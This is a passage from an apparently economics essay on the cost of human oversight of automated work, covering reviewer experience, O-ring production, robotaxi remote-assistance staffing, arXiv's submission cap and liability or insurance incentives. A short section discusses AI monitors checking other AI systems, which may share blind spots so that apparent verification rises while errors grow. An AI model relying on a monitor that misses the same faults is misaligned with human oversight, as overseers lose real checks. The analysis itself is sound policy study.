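Automation can also reduce the supply of experienced people. In the simplified version of the model, a person's stock of experience settles at the amount they practice each year divided by the share of experience they lose each year. Someone who practices 1,000 hours a year and loses 10 percent a year ends up with a stock of 10,000 hours. If machines take over half of the practice, the stock falls to 5,000 hours and the cost to verify doubles. Practice on simulators can replace the lost work, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. But the doubling depends on the model's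 assumption that the cost to verify is inversely proportional to experience, and the paper doesn't measure how much more slowly inexperienced reviewers work.

Another strong assumption is that doubling the feedback delay doubles the cost to verify, even if a reviewer spends the same ten minutes on the task. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting the risk that a company carries until it learns whether the work was good. That makes sense for a venture investment, but it means their "cost to verify" does not measure labor and can't simply be added to a payroll.

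The theory's central claim is that checking will stay expensive because people have to do it. Machine-checked proofs are an exception, and AI screening is a more doubtful one. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI that checks another AI may have the same blind spots, so the share of work that appears verified rises while the error rate gets worse. They include a penalty for this in their model but don't estimate its size. Replacing people with software doesn't always make checking worse, however. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, the AI screen caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

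### Why the remaining human tasks may gain value

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion for workers. Their model multiplies the quality of every task to get the quality of the finished product, so one poor component can ruin the whole. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

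Suppose a job has five tasks, each done at 90 percent quality, and the product's quality is those five figures multiplied together, or 59 percent. If a machine then does four of the tasks at 99 percent, the product's quality rises to 86 percent. Improving the remaining human task from 90 to 95 percent would have added 3.3 percentage points before the automation and adds 4.8 after it. The person can also spend the whole day on that task instead of a fifth of it. Workers' income can therefore rise when machines take over part of a job.

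If the remaining human task is oversight, a company should want to pay more for good reviewers as its machines improve, provided someone rewards the better product. The company gains little from better quality when customers can't tell carefully reviewed code from unreviewed code, or won't find out for a year.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may automate tasks in bundles, even if the machines improve gradually. Staffing could then stay level for years and drop suddenly, as it does when a robotaxi company removes its safety drivers. A steady on-duty ratio over several years would therefore be weak evidence that oversight had reached its lowest possible cost.

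### The case for cheaper oversight

Oversight labor per machine can fall greatly as machines need help less often and larger pools of staff provide it more efficiently. The small company in the call-center calculation had seven agents for 600 requests an hour, and 32 percent of requests had to wait. Suppose its fleet grows tenfold while the request rate per car falls by 80 percent. It now gets 1,200 requests an hour, and 13 agents can answer them with 29 percent waiting. The company needs 81 percent fewer agents per car, but nearly twice as many in total.

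*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) uses a queueing model to study remote support centers and finds them far more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. The paper considers a system in which software simulates several possible futures for a car that is about to need help and sends each one to a different person, so that the answers are ready before the car reaches the problem.

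The drawback is that one uncertain car creates many tasks at once, while the usual staffing formula assumes that requests arrive one at a time. By a standard approximation, if the same number of tasks arrived in groups of seven, a center would need about twice as many spare staff, or about 12 instead of six for a center with 50 busy agents. That is still a small increase compared with employing one driver per car.

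Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, cites his earlier estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The estimate is based on the assumptions that a car needs help once every 397 hours and that each request takes five minutes. Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, so operators would spend about 21 million hours helping. Each operator would be busy for about 1,100 hours a year, which is a reasonable workload.

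The request rate is the weak point because it measures how often Waymo's test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode in 2018, not how often driverless cars request help. At that rate, the 1,200 to 1,600 Waymo cars moving at a typical moment in early 2026 would have kept about a third of one agent busy. Waymo had 70 agents on duty, more than 200 times as many. Some were waiting for requests or dealing with emergencies, but idle time can't explain most of a gap that large.

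About 12 million vehicles are on American roads at an average moment, according to Goodall. At Waymo's ratio of one agent for every 17 to 23 moving cars, overseeing them all would take 500,000 to 700,000 agents on duty and roughly 2.6 to 3.5 million on the payroll. Much of this would be new paid work, even though each car needed very little of it, because most people now drive themselves without pay. The number would probably be far lower by the time every car drove itself, since requests per mile are falling and a national pool of agents would be very efficient. But the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and robotaxi companies withhold the request rate needed to choose between them.

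Even a national pool of operators could be overwhelmed if every car in one city needed help at once. Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at a typical moment. If an emergency stopped all of them, there would be almost eight vehicles for each of the country's 19,072 operators, even if every operator were available.

### Rationing at arXiv

An organization that can't hire more reviewers can also limit how much work it accepts. arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before journal review, did this in October 2026. Volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear, and their time is as limited as that of paid staff.

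*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few who went well above it. On October 1, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month as a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

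Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by almost 3 percent a month on average. The cap may have slowed the growth, though one month of data is too little to tell.

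A per-person limit on submissions doesn't limit the total. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them. The cap also doesn't affect researchers who have gone from submitting one paper a year to six. It mainly protects moderators from a few very prolific people.

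Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting the pace of science to fit its volunteers' available time. Researchers who use AI to do good work quickly have to wait, and rejected papers count toward their limit. The October record weakens the claim that the cap controls how much science appears, but the complaint about individual researchers is fair, because the cap treats careful and careless papers alike. A fee, a faster automated check or more moderators would each ration differently. For example, a fee would favor people with money, while an automated check would favor papers that look conventional.

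Rationing has an advantage over reading less because it shows the people submitting work that reviewers' time is short. A researcher whose third paper has to wait knows that arXiv has run out of moderators' time, whereas when the software company let more changes through unreviewed, the drop in checking was visible only in its records.

### Why companies may buy too little oversight

A company compares the cost of oversight with the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose a $50 review removes a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 million of harm. The review prevents $100 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But if the company would pay for only 30 percent of the harm, the review saves it $30, and it will skip it. Others bear the rest. After the San Francisco power cut, for instance, city dispatchers and firefighters did work that Waymo didn't pay for.

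Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unverified AI work a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a harm to people outside the transaction). Competition can make the problem worse, because a company that skips reviews can charge less than one that pays for them, and customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. The value of good oversight is also hard to show to a manager who wants to cut costs, since its main result is preventing accidents.

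Some companies bear enough of the losses they cause to be careful. A pedestrian accident led Cruise to stop its driverless service, for example, which cost it far more than the injury did. A company that fears the same outcome may spend more on oversight than the direct damage would justify. Waymo's checks at dark traffic lights suggest that companies can also pay for human confirmation that adds more delay than safety. Underspending is therefore most likely when harm is hard to trace, spread over many people or slow to appear, as with security holes in software.

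Legal liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes. With full liability in the example, the $50 review saves the company $100, so it buys the review. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, liability raises the verification budget, and a larger budget can never reduce the set of tasks that are worth verifying. Their proof doesn't show how much more oversight a particular law would produce. Liability does little when victims can't prove what went wrong or when the company can't pay. A start-up with $200,000 can't lose $1 million, so the $50 review is worth only $20 to it.

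Mandatory insurance can close that gap, because the insurer pays the full $1 million and charges a premium in advance. The company then has a reason to buy the review if doing so lowers its premium by more than $50. To offer that discount, the insurer needs to know whether the company's reviewers do their job. If it charges every company the same premium, careful review saves a company nothing on insurance. New AI systems have little accident history, so insurers may at first have to judge oversight by things they can count, such as staff and working hours.

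Required staffing ratios don't depend on proving harm or setting the right premium. They fix the number of seats at the number of machines divided by the legal ratio. Under a ratio like China's, neither a lower request rate nor a larger pool would save any oversight labor. The requirement would make each additional machine more expensive, which could slow the growth of the fleet and leave more driving to humans. Whether that makes the roads safer depends on how well the machines drive compared with the people they would replace.

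Catalini and colleagues propose tying the amount of AI work a company may deploy to how much of it the company can verify. They define the risk as the product of the amount of work agents do, the share of it that nobody has reliably verified, and how far the agents' behavior departs from what people want. Under a fixed limit on that risk, a company that went from verifying 80 percent of its agents' work to 90 percent could run twice as many agents, because the unverified share would fall from 20 percent to 10. Unlike a fixed ratio, this would reward better tools as well as more staff. But a regulator would need to measure how far the agents depart from what people want, and the company would have a strong incentive to count a quick approval as verification.
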